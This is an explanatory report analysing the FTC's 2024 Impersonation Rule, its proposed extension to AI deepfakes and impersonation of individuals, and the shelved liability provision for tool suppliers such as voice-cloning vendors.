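# The FTC's 2024 impersonation rule and its proposal to cover AI deepfakes of individuals

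## What the 2024 rule bans and what it lets the FTC do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's main consumer protection agency. On February 15, 2024, it finalized the Impersonation Rule, which bans posing as a government body or a business to deceive people in commerce. The same day, it proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals and to firms that supply the tools for impersonation. The FTC cited AI-generated deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person) as a reason for the extension. The proposal takes its wording and remedies from the finished rule, so its effect would depend largely on how that rule works.

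The FTC's basic power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decision. Phoning a pensioner, pretending to be from the tax office and demanding payment easily meets that test. Impersonation scams were therefore illegal well before 2024, and the FTC had a long record of suing the people who ran them.

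### How the FTC made the rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deception in general terms. Section 18 lets the FTC issue trade regulation rules, which define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Congress set the procedure for these rules in 1975, and it has more steps than ordinary federal rulemaking. The FTC first publishes an advance notice asking for comments before it proposes any text. It then publishes a proposed rule and takes comments on that. Interested parties can ask for an informal hearing, where they can make oral statements but may cross-examine only on disputed material facts. When the FTC issues the final rule, it must explain how widespread the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what economic effect it expects the rule to have.

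The rulemaking on impersonation took a little over two years. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), the advance notice of December 23, 2021 drew 164 comments, none of which opposed starting a rulemaking. The FTC published its proposed rule on October 17, 2022 and received 78 more comments. Two commenters asked to speak, which required the agency to hold an informal hearing, its first in several decades. Fourteen parties spoke by video at the hearing on May 4, 2023. There was no cross-examination because the FTC had found no material facts in dispute.

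The FTC had little difficulty showing that impersonation was widespread. Consumers' reported losses to government impersonators rose from $445 million in 2021 to $513 million in 2022, and their reported losses to business impersonators rose from $453 million to $670 million.

The three commissioners then in office, all Democrats, approved the rule 3-0. The official text came out on March 1, 2024, and the rule took effect on April 1. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) noted that the FTC had not finished a new trade regulation rule since 1980. She partly credited the speed of this one to a 2021 revision of the FTC's internal procedures, which until then had added requirements beyond those in the statute.

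### Why write a rule against something already illegal

The FTC wanted the rule mainly for the remedies. For about forty years it had relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and it had used the same lawsuits to get money back for victims. In April 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not authorize monetary relief, including redress, the money returned to harmed consumers. The FTC could still use Section 13(b) to shut a scam down.

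That left Section 19, which offers two routes to redress. Which one is open depends on whether the defendant has broken a rule. Suppose a company has taken $5 million from student borrowers by pretending to work with the Department of Education. If no rule covers the conduct, the FTC has to proceed like this:

1. It brings an administrative case and issues a final cease-and-desist order against the company.
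2. The company can appeal, and the order may not become final until the appeal is over.
3. The FTC then files a second case, this time in federal court, and has to prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. Deception under Section 5 is not enough, since a company can deceive people without meaning to.
4. If it wins that too, the court can order refunds.

If a rule covers the conduct, the FTC files one case in federal court and asks for refunds there. It has to show that the company broke the rule and that consumers lost money as a result, but it doesn't have to show what the company knew.

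A rule also lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the Treasury, not to the victims. To win them, the FTC must establish that the defendant had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the act was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A defendant who had no way of knowing could therefore owe refunds but no penalty, though probably few impostors are in that position. The FTC put the maximum at $53,088 per violation in April 2025, and Mendoza (2026), in *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers*, gave the same figure at the end of October 2026. A scheme with thousands of victims could in theory lead to enormous penalties, but in practice the defendants' remaining assets limit what the FTC can collect.

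The rule made almost nothing illegal that was legal before. The FTC argued that, for that reason, it would cost honest businesses nothing. The rule is also a narrow fix, because *AMG* still applies to every kind of deception that no rule covers. Khan conceded that rulemaking was no substitute for a new statute.

### The text

The rule's prohibitions are in two short sections with the same structure, § 461.2 for governments and § 461.3 for businesses. Each makes it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" a government entity or a business, or one of its officers, and to materially misrepresent an affiliation with one, including its endorsement or sponsorship. Both prohibitions cover direct and implied falsehoods, but only in or affecting commerce. Falsely saying "This is the Social Security Administration" would fall under the first prohibition, and falsely saying "we handle applications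 for the Department of Education" would fall under the second. The second covers a lot of conduct because many debt-relief companies operate openly under their own names and lie only about whom they work with.

The rule defines its terms broadly. "Government" includes federal, state, local and tribal bodies. "Officer" includes executives, officials, employees and agents, so the rule covers the scammers Mendoza describes, who text people as FTC "agents" and send photos of fake identity cards as proof. "Business" includes nonprofits. This definition concerns the organization being impersonated, so the rule covers a for-profit scammer who poses as a charity, even though the FTC generally has no power to sue a nonprofit corporation.

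The 2022 draft made it unlawful to falsely pose as a government or business, and most of the argument over its wording was about how much that covered. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit that opposed the rule, pointed out that a literal reading would cover someone who went to a Halloween party dressed as an FTC commissioner or a Microsoft executive. Another commenter, William MacLeod, worried about fictional characters in television advertisements. In response, the FTC required a connection to commerce and added the word "materially", which it defined as "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". The FTC's view is that the rule now excludes costumes, parody and political speech. This seems to me a real improvement, since it ties the ban to the test of deception that courts already apply under Section 5.

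The FTC refused to add an intent requirement. M3AAWG, an anti-abuse industry group, had asked for a definition modeled on the federal crime of impersonation, which would have limited the rule to people with "clear intent and specific knowledge". The FTC answered that its statute has no such requirement and that nothing in the record called for one.

The agency gave a dozen examples of conduct the rule covers and stressed that the list was not exhaustive. They include an email address that imitates the ".gov" ending, a website whose address spells "Microsoft" with an *r* and an *n* in place of the *m*, and an advertisement that poses as a government office and appears next to search results for government services. A caller who claims to be from "card member services" also breaks the rule, even without naming a bank. The FTC's announcement gives a similar example of a caller who claims to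 be "from the Clerk's Office" to make the listener think of a court.

The rule applies whatever technology the scammer uses. It covers a scammer who clones the voice of a real tax official, which is posing as a government officer, but not one who clones the voice of someone's grandson, because it is limited to impersonation of governments and businesses. The FTC cited voice cloning as a reason to keep its list of examples open. It left impersonation of individuals to its separate proposal, and it also held back the 2022 draft's clause on supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation.

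### The objection to having a rule at all

The 78 comments on the draft were generally favorable, but most took no clear position on whether the FTC should adopt it. Many people only described scams they had encountered. Six commenters urged the FTC to adopt the text unchanged, including the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Scammers impersonate both offices, and neither has its own enforcement powers against them.

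Only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation answered that the FTC should not finalize the rule. It wanted the agency to "abandon its Section 18 rulemaking ambitions" and instead bring individual cases in federal court when consumers had suffered concrete harm. It also argued that the draft was too open-ended to give people fair notice of what was forbidden. The FTC replied that Congress had created the Section 18 procedure in 1975 for making rules like this one, and that it gives the public ample opportunity to take part.

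That reply shows that the FTC was allowed to write a rule, but the foundation's objection was slightly different. The FTC answers it better in its discussion of *AMG*. After 2021, the FTC could stop a scam by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b), but it could not use that section to return victims' money. Case-by-case enforcement without a rule would therefore have left victims waiting for the longer Section 19 route. The foundation's complaint about fair notice was stronger, and the FTC partly addressed it by changing the text.

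### Enforcement since April 2024

The FTC used the rule, for example, in its case against Superior Servicing, a student loan debt relief company. It alleged that the company pretended to be affiliated with the Department of Education, collected illegal advance fees and took millions of dollars from borrowers. A federal court in Nevada issued a temporary restraining order on November 22, 2024 and a preliminary injunction two weeks later. The FTC then added five more companies and two individuals to the suit. In September 2025 it announced settlements that permanently banned the two individuals from the debt relief industry and required them to turn over their assets. A third operator accepted a ban in February 2026, and in June 2026 the judge entered a default order against all six companies.

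That took about nineteen months from the first restraining order to the last judgment. Without a rule, the FTC could well have spent as long on the administrative order alone.

The sums are clearer in a tax-relief case that the FTC and Nevada brought against American Tax Service. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising law firms, the company was accused of sending letters that looked like official notices and warned people that they had been "flagged" for possible tax enforcement. Its staff allegedly told panicked callers that relief programs were about to close and that they had to pay at once. A court halted the operation in October 2025. The FTC put consumers' losses in the tens of millions and said the defendants agreed to surrender over $8 million in cash and further assets. The proposed order would also ban them from impersonating governments, businesses or individuals, although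 the rule itself does not cover the impersonation of individuals.

It is hard to tell how much of this the FTC owes to the Impersonation Rule, because it rarely relies on that rule alone. GALA reports that in another debt-relief suit the FTC also invoked the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists a similar combination in a student loan case from April 2026. A violation of the Telemarketing Sales Rule already gives the FTC the short route to redress, as well as civil penalties, so the Impersonation Rule is probably a useful extra count against schemes that run on phone sales and advance fees. It should make more difference against scams that never involve telemarketing, such as a fake website that takes payments.

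The FTC does some of its enforcement without going to court. When it finds a website that imitates its own, it writes to the domain registrar, the company that registered the address, and asks it to remove the site. The FTC reported that in the rule's first year, registrars took down 13 such sites and the agency brought five cases.

The FTC updated its record in October 2026 in a release titled *FTC Highlights Efforts to Combat Imposter Scams and Protect Consumers*. Since the rule took effect, the agency had removed 19 fake FTC websites and secured more than $80 million in redress, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). Mendoza reports 14 enforcement actions.

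The $80 million is less than the $106.8 million judgment that a federal court had entered a week earlier against the operators of a single debt relief scheme, which posed as banks and government agencies (Newsroom America, *Court Permanently Shuts Down Debt Relief Scheme That Impersonated Banks*, 2026). Either the FTC left that case out of its total or, more likely, it counts what it expects to collect rather than what courts say defendants owe. The total covers two and a half years of enforcement but equals a little over 2% of the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

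The FTC's summaries of the Superior Servicing and American Tax Service cases do not mention AI. Neither do its summaries of the cases against Panda Benefit, another student loan scheme, which the FTC says took more than $20.3 million, and Innovative Partners, which allegedly posed as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. The full complaints may contain details that the summaries leave out, but the main deceptions in these cases were false claims of affiliation, which required only a letterhead or a phone script.

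## The proposed ban on impersonating individuals

The FTC proposed a new § 461.4, the individuals provision, to extend the Impersonation Rule to callers like the fake grandson. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on March 1, 2024, alongside the final rule. It uses almost the same wording as the rule's bans on impersonating governments and businesses.

### What the provision would prohibit

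Section 461.4 has two parts. The first would make it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" an individual, directly or by implication, in or affecting commerce. A scammer who builds a dating profile around a stranger's photographs would violate this part. The second would prohibit materially misrepresenting an affiliation with an individual, including that person's endorsement or sponsorship. A company that runs a fake video of a singer praising its skin cream would violate the second part, and perhaps the first as well.

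The proposal defines an individual as "a person, entity, or party, whether real or fictitious", that is not a business or a government. The word "fictitious" matters most for romance scams, in which the scammer often invents the lover. Without it, a defendant could argue that he had impersonated nobody. The words "entity, or party" extend the definition to any that the rule's two existing bans miss, though the FTC gave no example of one.

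The agency did list six kinds of conduct that the provision would cover, and it left the list open:

- calling, messaging or otherwise contacting someone while posing as an individual or an individual's affiliate
- sending mail that carries an individual's address, identifying details or likeness
- creating a website or social media account that impersonates an individual
- creating or spoofing an email address with an individual's name
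- placing advertisements, including dating profiles, that pose as an individual or an affiliate
- using an individual's identifying details or likeness on a letterhead, a website, an email or anywhere else

### One tool, three calls

Suppose a fraud ring can clone voices from short recordings. It phones a student's grandmother in his voice and asks for $5,000 in bail money. It then uses the voice of a company's finance chief to tell an accounts clerk to wire $80,000 to a new supplier. Finally, it uses a real tax official's voice to demand $3,000 from a taxpayer. All three calls are deceptive under Section 5, but the FTC's remedies differ.

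| Cloned voice | Does the 2024 rule apply? | What the FTC can seek now | What § 461.4 would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandson | No | An injunction, and redress by the longer Section 19 route; no civil penalties for a first offense | Redress through a single federal case, and civil penalties |
| Finance chief | Yes, under § 461.3 | An injunction, redress through a single federal case, and civil penalties | Nothing in practice |
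| Tax official | Yes, under § 461.2 | An injunction, redress through a single federal case, and civil penalties | Nothing in practice |

The rule covers the finance chief's call because executives count as officers. Section 19 allows redress for companies as well as consumers, so the employer could get its money back if the FTC found the money. The call might also violate § 461.4, since a finance chief is an individual, but the FTC wouldn't need the extra count.

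The grandmother therefore has the weakest protection against essentially the same fraud. She would be better protected if the "grandson" passed the phone to someone posing as a police officer, because the 2024 rule covers that impersonation. The Telemarketing Sales Rule probably wouldn't help her, since the caller isn't selling anything. The FTC acknowledged in an endnote that existing rules reach some impersonation scams, but argued that many fall outside all of them.

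The rule's definition of "materially" concerns decisions about goods or services, which fits a fake tax-relief company better than a scammer posing as a grandson in trouble. The FTC plainly meant to cover grandparent scams, since it named them as a target, and a court would probably accept that buying gift cards or wiring money involves goods or services. A defendant could still argue otherwise, but the FTC could settle the question by adding payments to the definition.

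### What it would leave out

Section 461.4 is limited to commerce, so it would exclude some of the most harmful deepfakes. It would not normally cover a student who makes a sexual deepfake to humiliate a classmate, or a campaigner who clones a candidate's voice to tell voters to stay at home, because neither is trying to influence a purchase or a payment.

Section 461.4 would also do little for the person whose face or voice an impostor uses, beyond stopping or deterring impostors. Redress goes to the consumers who lost money, and the FTC Act gives private parties no right to sue. The FTC nonetheless cited harm to "impersonated individuals" in its press release as a reason for acting.

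*Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (Fergusson, Frascella and colleagues, 2024), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and five other consumer groups, identified another gap. The groups supported the provision but gave the example of the recovery scam, in which someone contacts a recent fraud victim and offers to get the money back. The scammer may claim to be a lawyer or fraud investigator while using their real name, and so may not be posing as any other individual. The groups asked the FTC to cover false claims to belong to a "type of individuals", such as doctors or veterans.

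I think this request stretches the idea of impersonation too far, although a false claim to be a lawyer can do as much damage as a false name. The groups also had in mind well-intended chatbots that present bad advice as if it came from a professional. A rule covering those chatbots would regulate false credentials and unreliable advice, and the FTC would need different evidence to justify it.

A larger limitation is that the FTC has to find the impostor before it can recover anything. Fergusson and colleagues argued that this is generally impossible because scammers hide their tracks, operate abroad or have no assets left to seize. Some of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims forced to work by criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia. The FTC conceded that research on deterrence finds that the likelihood of getting caught influences behavior more than the severity of the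 punishment. Section 461.4 would increase the punishment and give the FTC a more direct way to obtain refunds, but it would do little to help the agency find impostors. It would probably work best against those with a business and a bank account in the United States.

### How much people lose

The FTC had plenty of evidence that these scams are common. From 2019 through 2023, consumers reported 152,696 cases of family and friend impersonation, with losses of about $339 million, and 307,370 romance scams, with losses of about $4.978 billion. Reported losses from romance scams, which the 2024 rule left out, averaged almost $1 billion a year, more than people reported losing in 2022 to either government or business impersonators.

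The typical loss is much smaller than those totals suggest. In each quarter of 2022 and 2023, the median loss was between $1,850 and $2,400 for romance scams and between $614 and $800 for family and friend impersonation. Dividing the five-year totals by the number of reports gives averages of about $16,200 and $2,200, respectively. A minority of victims who lost very large sums must account for much of the romance total. The National Consumers League (2024), commenting with other consumer groups, stressed that many people lose far more than the median.

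People aged 60 and over reported losing $213 million to romance scams in 2021, and the figure rose by 13% in 2022. EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Written Testimony* (2025) cites an FTC figure of $277 million for 2023, a further rise of more than 15%. The true losses are probably higher, because many victims are ashamed to come forward. EPIC also cites a survey by the security company Malwarebytes in which 40% of romance scam victims had told nobody what happened.

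The latest FTC total, $3.5 billion for 2025, covers all kinds of impostors. It is about 30% above the $2.7 billion Khan cited for 2023, but the totals alone do not show how much of the increase came from people posing as lovers or relatives.

None of these figures separates scams that used AI from scams that didn't. The FTC sorts imposter reports into types such as romance scams, and the searches it describes in the endnotes to its figures used no category for AI. Reports would be hard to sort that way reliably, since someone who gets a frightening call often can't tell a cloned voice from a good mimic. One woman told the FTC in February 2022, before voice-cloning tools were in wide use, that callers like the one who posed as her grandson "sound so true and reliable".

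Surveys offer weak evidence about AI scams. EPIC cites a survey of 3,000 adults, which a British bank publicized in 2024. More than a quarter said that an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, and about 8% said they would send money to a friend or relative who asked, even if the call seemed strange. The first number measures what people believe happened to them, and it is hard to know how many were right. The second is more useful because it suggests that scammers could make money even with an imperfect clone.

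### AI in the announcement and in the proposal

The FTC nonetheless presented the proposal to the public as a response to AI. It titled the press release "FTC Proposes New Protections to Combat AI Impersonation of Individuals" and quoted Khan as saying that fraudsters were using AI to impersonate people "with eerie precision and at a much wider scale". In her separate statement, Khan described chatbots that draft phishing emails from a target's social media posts, and voice clones of relatives in distress or of celebrities selling fake goods.

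The proposal hardly discusses AI. The word "deepfakes" appears once in the main text of the Federal Register notice, where the FTC summarizes an earlier suggestion from the anti-abuse group M3AAWG. The FTC explains how the provision applies to AI in endnote 98, where it confirms that the provision covers voice cloning if its use otherwise meets the rule's tests, and briefly defines audio deepfakes. None of the FTC's seven numbered questions for the public mentions AI.

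The proposed provision bans impersonation whatever technology the scammer uses, so the FTC does not have to prove how much AI has contributed. To adopt the provision, the FTC has to show that the practice it bans is widespread. It had five years of loss figures for impersonation, but no comparable figures for impersonation with AI. The wording will also still apply when scammers move on to new tools.

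However, the press release made § 461.4 sound more like an AI regulation than it is. The provision would neither require anyone to label synthetic media nor restrict what voice-cloning software can do. The supplier provision was the part of the proposal aimed at AI companies.

### What the commenters wanted

The idea of covering individuals came largely from the public. In the first round of comments, state attorneys general told the FTC that their consumer protection agencies received thousands of complaints a year about scams that did not fit the government or business categories, such as grandparent and romance scams. AARP, which represents older Americans, later urged the FTC to cover these scams and put reported losses from romance scams at over $500 million in 2021.

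By 2024 the technology industry agreed that the rule should cover individuals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in generative AI, supported the extension, according to the FTC's hearing notice. *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024), from a trade association of nearly 400 companies, also supported it and described it as filling a gap in the existing rule. TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, generally supported the FTC's power to prohibit the impersonation of individuals. The industry had little to lose by agreeing, since § 461.4 would make the impostors liable and not the companies whose products they use.

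Consumer groups supported the provision. Consumer Reports shared accounts from members who felt "vulnerable" or "shaken by the experience" after scammers posing as relatives contacted them. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024) wanted the ban to cover risks from generative AI and immersive technologies such as virtual worlds. The FTC's open-ended list of examples probably covers these already.

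TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, was warier and described the proposal as "greatly expanding the scope of the rule" to include private citizens. But both factual disputes it asked the FTC to resolve were about the supplier provision.

The word "fictitious" raises the hardest questions about the text. Novelists use pen names, streamers perform as invented characters, and call-center workers often give customers a made-up first name. The FTC asked commenters whether its definition was ambiguous. Commenters on the 2022 draft of the rule had raised similar worries about costumes and advertising characters, and the FTC then limited the rule to impersonation that is both material and false. Those limits would help here too. A call-center worker's alias isn't material because it doesn't normally affect what the customer buys, and an obvious parody doesn't falsely pose as anyone, even if the comedian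 charges for it. The limits should also answer most free-speech objections, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

Some cases would remain uncertain. For example, a publisher might sell a survival memoir under the name of a person who never existed, and many readers would not have bought it as a novel. Section 461.4 could well apply. Section 5 could already apply, but the rule would add the risk of civil penalties. The FTC could reduce the uncertainty by discussing pseudonyms when it issues a final rule, as it discussed costumes in 2024.

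Virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, raise the same problem in a newer form. Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that investigates misleading marketing, mentioned them in a comment it summarizes in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. The comment also covered celebrity scams, fake dating profiles and sellers who steal people's photographs to advertise knockoffs. Those other three fit the FTC's six examples easily.

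It is less clear whether the ban would cover virtual influencers, and the FTC did not address the question in its proposal. An owner who makes clear that the character is artificial is not falsely posing as a person. But if the character appears to be a real customer whose skin cleared up after using a cream, the owner has invented an individual to sell the cream, and the word "fictitious" seems to cover that.

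### The hearing of January 17, 2025

The FTC invited nine parties to speak by video for 15 minutes each. Six of them had asked for the hearing, but the FTC read the factual disputes they raised as all concerning the supplier provision, which it had by then set aside. That left only § 461.4 to discuss. The FTC found no disputed facts about it and planned no cross-examination. Truth in Advertising, which had said it would speak only if others wanted a hearing, gave an oral statement.

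The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group that runs the annual CES technology show, supported the provision. Grossman (2025) argued for CTA in *Testimony of J. David Grossman* that impersonating an individual can do as much harm as impersonating a business or government. He described a fraudster who copied a CTA employee's email signature and persuaded a company to wire thousands of dollars overseas for booth space that didn't exist. CTA's staff had also received texts in the name of its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, asking them to buy gift cards, and a few had fallen for it.

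Both examples are odd choices because the fraudsters posed as an organization's staff, which the 2024 rule already covers. Grossman made a stronger case when he pointed to the evidence about fake relatives and romantic partners, whom the existing rule does not cover.

EPIC and its partners focused on those scams in written testimony filed before the hearing. They cited a December 2024 FBI alert about criminals using AI-generated text, images and voices in romance scams. They also cited a BBC report from the same month about a retired lecturer who was skeptical at first but lost £17,000 to a scammer using deepfakes. "I am not a stupid person," the lecturer told the BBC, explaining that the scammer had convinced them the two would spend their lives together. A scammer who did the same to an American while posing only as a private person would violate Section 5 but not the 2024 rule.

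## The proposed liability for firms that supply the tools

The supplier provision, § 461.5, would have made a firm liable for providing goods or services if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. It drew most of the opposition to the 2024 proposal, and it developed from an earlier clause that the FTC had to withdraw.

### From the 2022 draft to § 461.5

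One sentence in the 2022 draft, then numbered § 461.4, covered suppliers by making it unlawful "to provide the means and instrumentalities for a violation" of the bans on impersonating governments and businesses. The FTC gave the example of someone who makes and sells fake IRS special agent badges. The main ban doesn't cover the badge maker because he never poses as an agent, but he equips the people who do.

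That case is easy because a fake badge has hardly any legitimate use. Commenters mostly wrote about other suppliers. State attorneys general told the FTC that impostors rely on call centers, mailing services, payment processors, dating websites and social media. Microsoft also named payment processors, and a trademark law firm added landlords, banks and the US Postal Service. The draft would have made suppliers liable even if they knew nothing about the scam. Its literal wording would have covered a phone company that carried a single fraudulent call.

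Twenty-two comments addressed the clause, and most supported it in some form. The Patent and Trademark Office, the Copyright Office and the recording industry's trade association wanted it unchanged. They argued that many impostors are abroad, out of reach of American courts, but buy services from American companies. Others warned that the clause risked strict liability, or liability without fault. William MacLeod said at the 2023 hearing, "People unaware of a fraud should not face massive liability for it."

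The critics disagreed about how to fix the proposal. USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, asked for a standard of "knowledge or reason to expect," and the American Bar Association's intellectual property section wanted at least "knew or should have known." The cable industry's association, NCTA, wanted liability to require actual knowledge and to cover only items that were themselves deceptive. M3AAWG wanted proof of willfulness or bad faith as well.

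The FTC left the clause out of the final rule and proposed § 461.5 in its place, with a standard of "knowledge or reason to know". The standard was close to what USTelecom and the bar association's section had requested. The FTC noted in the Federal Register that it had written similar standards into earlier rules. Under one of those rules, a home insulation retailer may not rely on a manufacturer's figures that it knows or should know are false.

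### AI in the press release, any firm in the text

In its press release, the FTC gave "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" as one example of a firm that the provision might cover. Khan also spoke of AI developers who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use their tools. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Rule Addressing Use of AI to Impersonate Individuals*, she wanted to "align responsibility with capability and control".

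Section 461.5 covers "goods or services" of any kind and does not mention AI, so it would apply to a payment processor or a phone carrier on the same terms as to a voice-cloning company. TechFreedom pointed out that it would also cover Photoshop.

The press release described firms that know their product "is being used" for impersonation, while the text of the proposed rule concerns goods or services that "will be used" for it. A vendor who learned of a scam only after a one-time sale would therefore probably not be liable for that sale, but one who kept renewing the scammer's subscription could be.

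### Why the FTC could not simply ban helping

The Telemarketing Sales Rule makes companies liable for assisting and facilitating someone else's fraud. The FTC can impose this indirect liability because Congress authorized it in the telemarketing statute. Sections 5 and 18 of the FTC Act contain no such authorization, as the FTC acknowledged in 2022 and 2024.

The FTC relied on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which someone who gives another the means of deceiving consumers violates Section 5 directly. It quoted two versions of the test. In a 1999 statement in *Shell Oil*, a majority of commissioners described a party that "passes on a false or misleading representation" with "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". A 1952 appeals court decision refers more broadly to placing in another's hands "a means of consummating a fraud". Unlike the *Shell Oil* version,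 the proposed § 461.5 does not require a false representation.

Opponents pointed to that gap. SIIA (2024), the software industry association, argued that the FTC had overstepped by proposing indirect liability. According to the FTC's hearing notice, the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that the FTC's record did not contain "even a single incident" of a supplier passing on a false representation.

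The case law is less clear than either side suggests. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. Retailers knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the company responsible. The FTC later applied the doctrine to makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and to organizers of pyramid schemes who gave recruits false sales material. Ferguson notes that the FTC calls this direct liability, but courts in the punch board cases described it as aiding and abetting.

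He also accepted that a supplier of a neutral product can be liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5. His main example was *Waltham Watch* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to mislead buyers about who had made its clocks. The clockmaker knew about this and did nothing, and the appeals court held it liable.

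### A voice-cloning vendor with abuse reports

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose voice-cloning tool to 200,000 subscribers. A user uploads a recording of a voice, types some text and downloads audio of that voice reading it. Most subscribers narrate videos or audiobooks, but one clones a student's voice and uses it to ask the student's grandmother for bail money.

A vendor of voice-cloning software probably hasn't passed on a false representation when a scammer uses the software to imitate someone's grandson. The scammer chooses the voice, the words and the listener, and the clip deceives nobody until the scammer presents it to the grandmother as her grandson. The FTC could reply that the vendor's software produced the imitation. That argument would be stronger if the vendor sold ready-made voices of tax officials, which would be much like selling fake badges. For an ordinary tool,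 the FTC would have to rely on cases like *Waltham Watch*, and the outcome would depend on what the vendor knew.

The table gives a likely reading of the two standards. No court has applied § 461.5, so the answers are estimates.

| What the vendor has received | Actual knowledge? | Reason to know? |
|---|---|---|
| News stories about voice-cloning scams in general | No | Probably not |
| Forty complaints that scammers used its tool, none identifying an account | Not about any particular customer | Arguable |
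| A bank's report identifying the scammer's account, which staff read before renewing it | Yes | Yes |
| The same report, sent to an inbox that nobody checks | Probably not | Yes |

The best argument for the FTC's standard is that if only actual knowledge counted, a vendor could protect itself by not reading its complaints. In 2022 the trade group CTA accepted liability for firms that "consciously avoid knowing" about a fraud, which might cover a vendor that deliberately left its complaint inbox unread.

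The forty anonymous complaints are the industry's best argument. Section 461.5 would apply to a vendor that had reason to know its services would be used for impersonation, but it doesn't specify by whom. Any company with 200,000 customers has reason to think that a few of them are crooks. Ferguson's version of the test is narrower because it concerns what the supplier knew about the particular person it supplied. The FTC could have added that limit to § 461.5, which would have met much of the industry's objection while still covering the vendor who ignored the bank's report.

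### The industry's objections

Most of the trade groups asked for more than that. TechNet wanted the provision to cover only firms that themselves provide deceptive claims or counterfeit items and have actual knowledge of the intended fraud. CTA wanted to limit it to goods or services "designed to deceive or defraud" and also require knowledge. Under either version, the voice-cloning vendor could read the bank's report, renew the scammer's account and still escape liability, because its tool is not itself deceptive. CTA said it could not support the ban on impersonating individuals unless the FTC narrowed the supplier provision.

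SIIA also asked the FTC to require actual knowledge for liability. It warned that the FTC's standard would put "innocent and unwitting third-party providers" at risk, deter legitimate business and make impersonation harder to eliminate. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, asked the agency to reconsider liability for generative AI providers.

At an FTC meeting in May 2024, TechFreedom argued that only "the largest, best-financed companies" could bear a constructive knowledge ("reason to know") standard, and that it could drive AI development out of the United States entirely. The concern about small firms is reasonable, since a startup can't easily investigate its users. But a standard based on the facts a company already has need not require it to investigate everyone, and reading a bank's report takes little effort. The warning that AI development could leave the country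 seems much too strong for a provision that, in the FTC's view, only restated existing law.

TechFreedom's other main argument concerned Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others create. In *FTC Impersonation Rule Unworkable, Violates Section 230*, TechFreedom lawyer Andy Jung argued that the law protects AI developers from liability for users' impersonations unless the developers "materially contributed to the unlawfulness" of the content. He acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about how far Section 230 applies to AI.

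A court could treat the audio from a voice-cloning tool as either the user's content or the vendor's. The user supplies the recording and the script, which suggests that the content is the user's. But the vendor's model generates the audio, whereas a social network merely hosts a user's clip.

Even if TechFreedom is right about AI tools, § 461.5 would still cover much that is unrelated to online content, such as printed badges. When the FTC proposed the 2022 draft, it wrote that the rule would remain subject to all existing legal limits. An AI company could therefore raise Section 230 as a defense in its own case, and the rest of the provision would survive.

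### Would it have changed anything?

The FTC said that § 461.5 would not change what was legal, because supplying the means and instrumentalities of deception already violated Section 5. It concluded that the amendments "would not create or impose any compliance costs". According to the FTC's hearing notice, Andreessen Horowitz disputed both statements and argued that the constructive knowledge standard would cause direct and indirect harm.

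The FTC's claim about costs is hard to accept. Even if the legal duty stayed the same, § 461.5 would have let the FTC seek civil penalties from suppliers who breached it and obtain redress by a shorter route. A sensible company would spend more on screening customers and reading complaints if a mistake could cost it more. The FTC also wanted the provision to deter suppliers, which it could hardly do without changing how some of them behaved.

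However, a company would not face penalties merely because it had reason to know that a customer was a scammer, since the FTC would still have to meet the separate knowledge test for them. The trade groups' fear of ruinous fines for an honest oversight was therefore somewhat exaggerated, although redress alone could be expensive.

Consumer groups saw added pressure on suppliers as the purpose of the provision. In a joint comment, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other groups said that the growth of generative AI made supplier liability increasingly timely, and that it would give "appropriate disincentives" to those who might otherwise support impersonators. They also wanted the FTC to make clear that liability extends to companies that give scammers access to AI tools developed by someone else, according to a summary by the Consumer Federation of America.

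That would matter for freely downloadable models, whose developers may never deal with the person who misuses them. A website that runs such a model for paying customers can check accounts and respond to complaints, so it is much better able to stop a scammer. The supplier may also be the only party with money in the United States, so this part of the proposal offered an alternative to finding impostors and collecting from them.

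### The FTC sets the provision aside

In its December 2024 hearing notice, the FTC announced that it had decided "not to proceed" with § 461.5 "at this time", which left it free to return to the idea. It gave no reason beyond "further consideration" and did not say that the critics were right about the law or the costs.

The decision greatly simplified the hearing. Six commenters had proposed disputed facts for it to resolve, and the FTC found that every one of them concerned § 461.5:

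- CTA, TechNet and SIIA all asked whether the provision would oblige companies to address misuse of their products, what that would cost, and whether it would hold back useful technology.
- CTA also questioned whether the provision fit the evidence on online fraud, and SIIA questioned the FTC's cost estimates.
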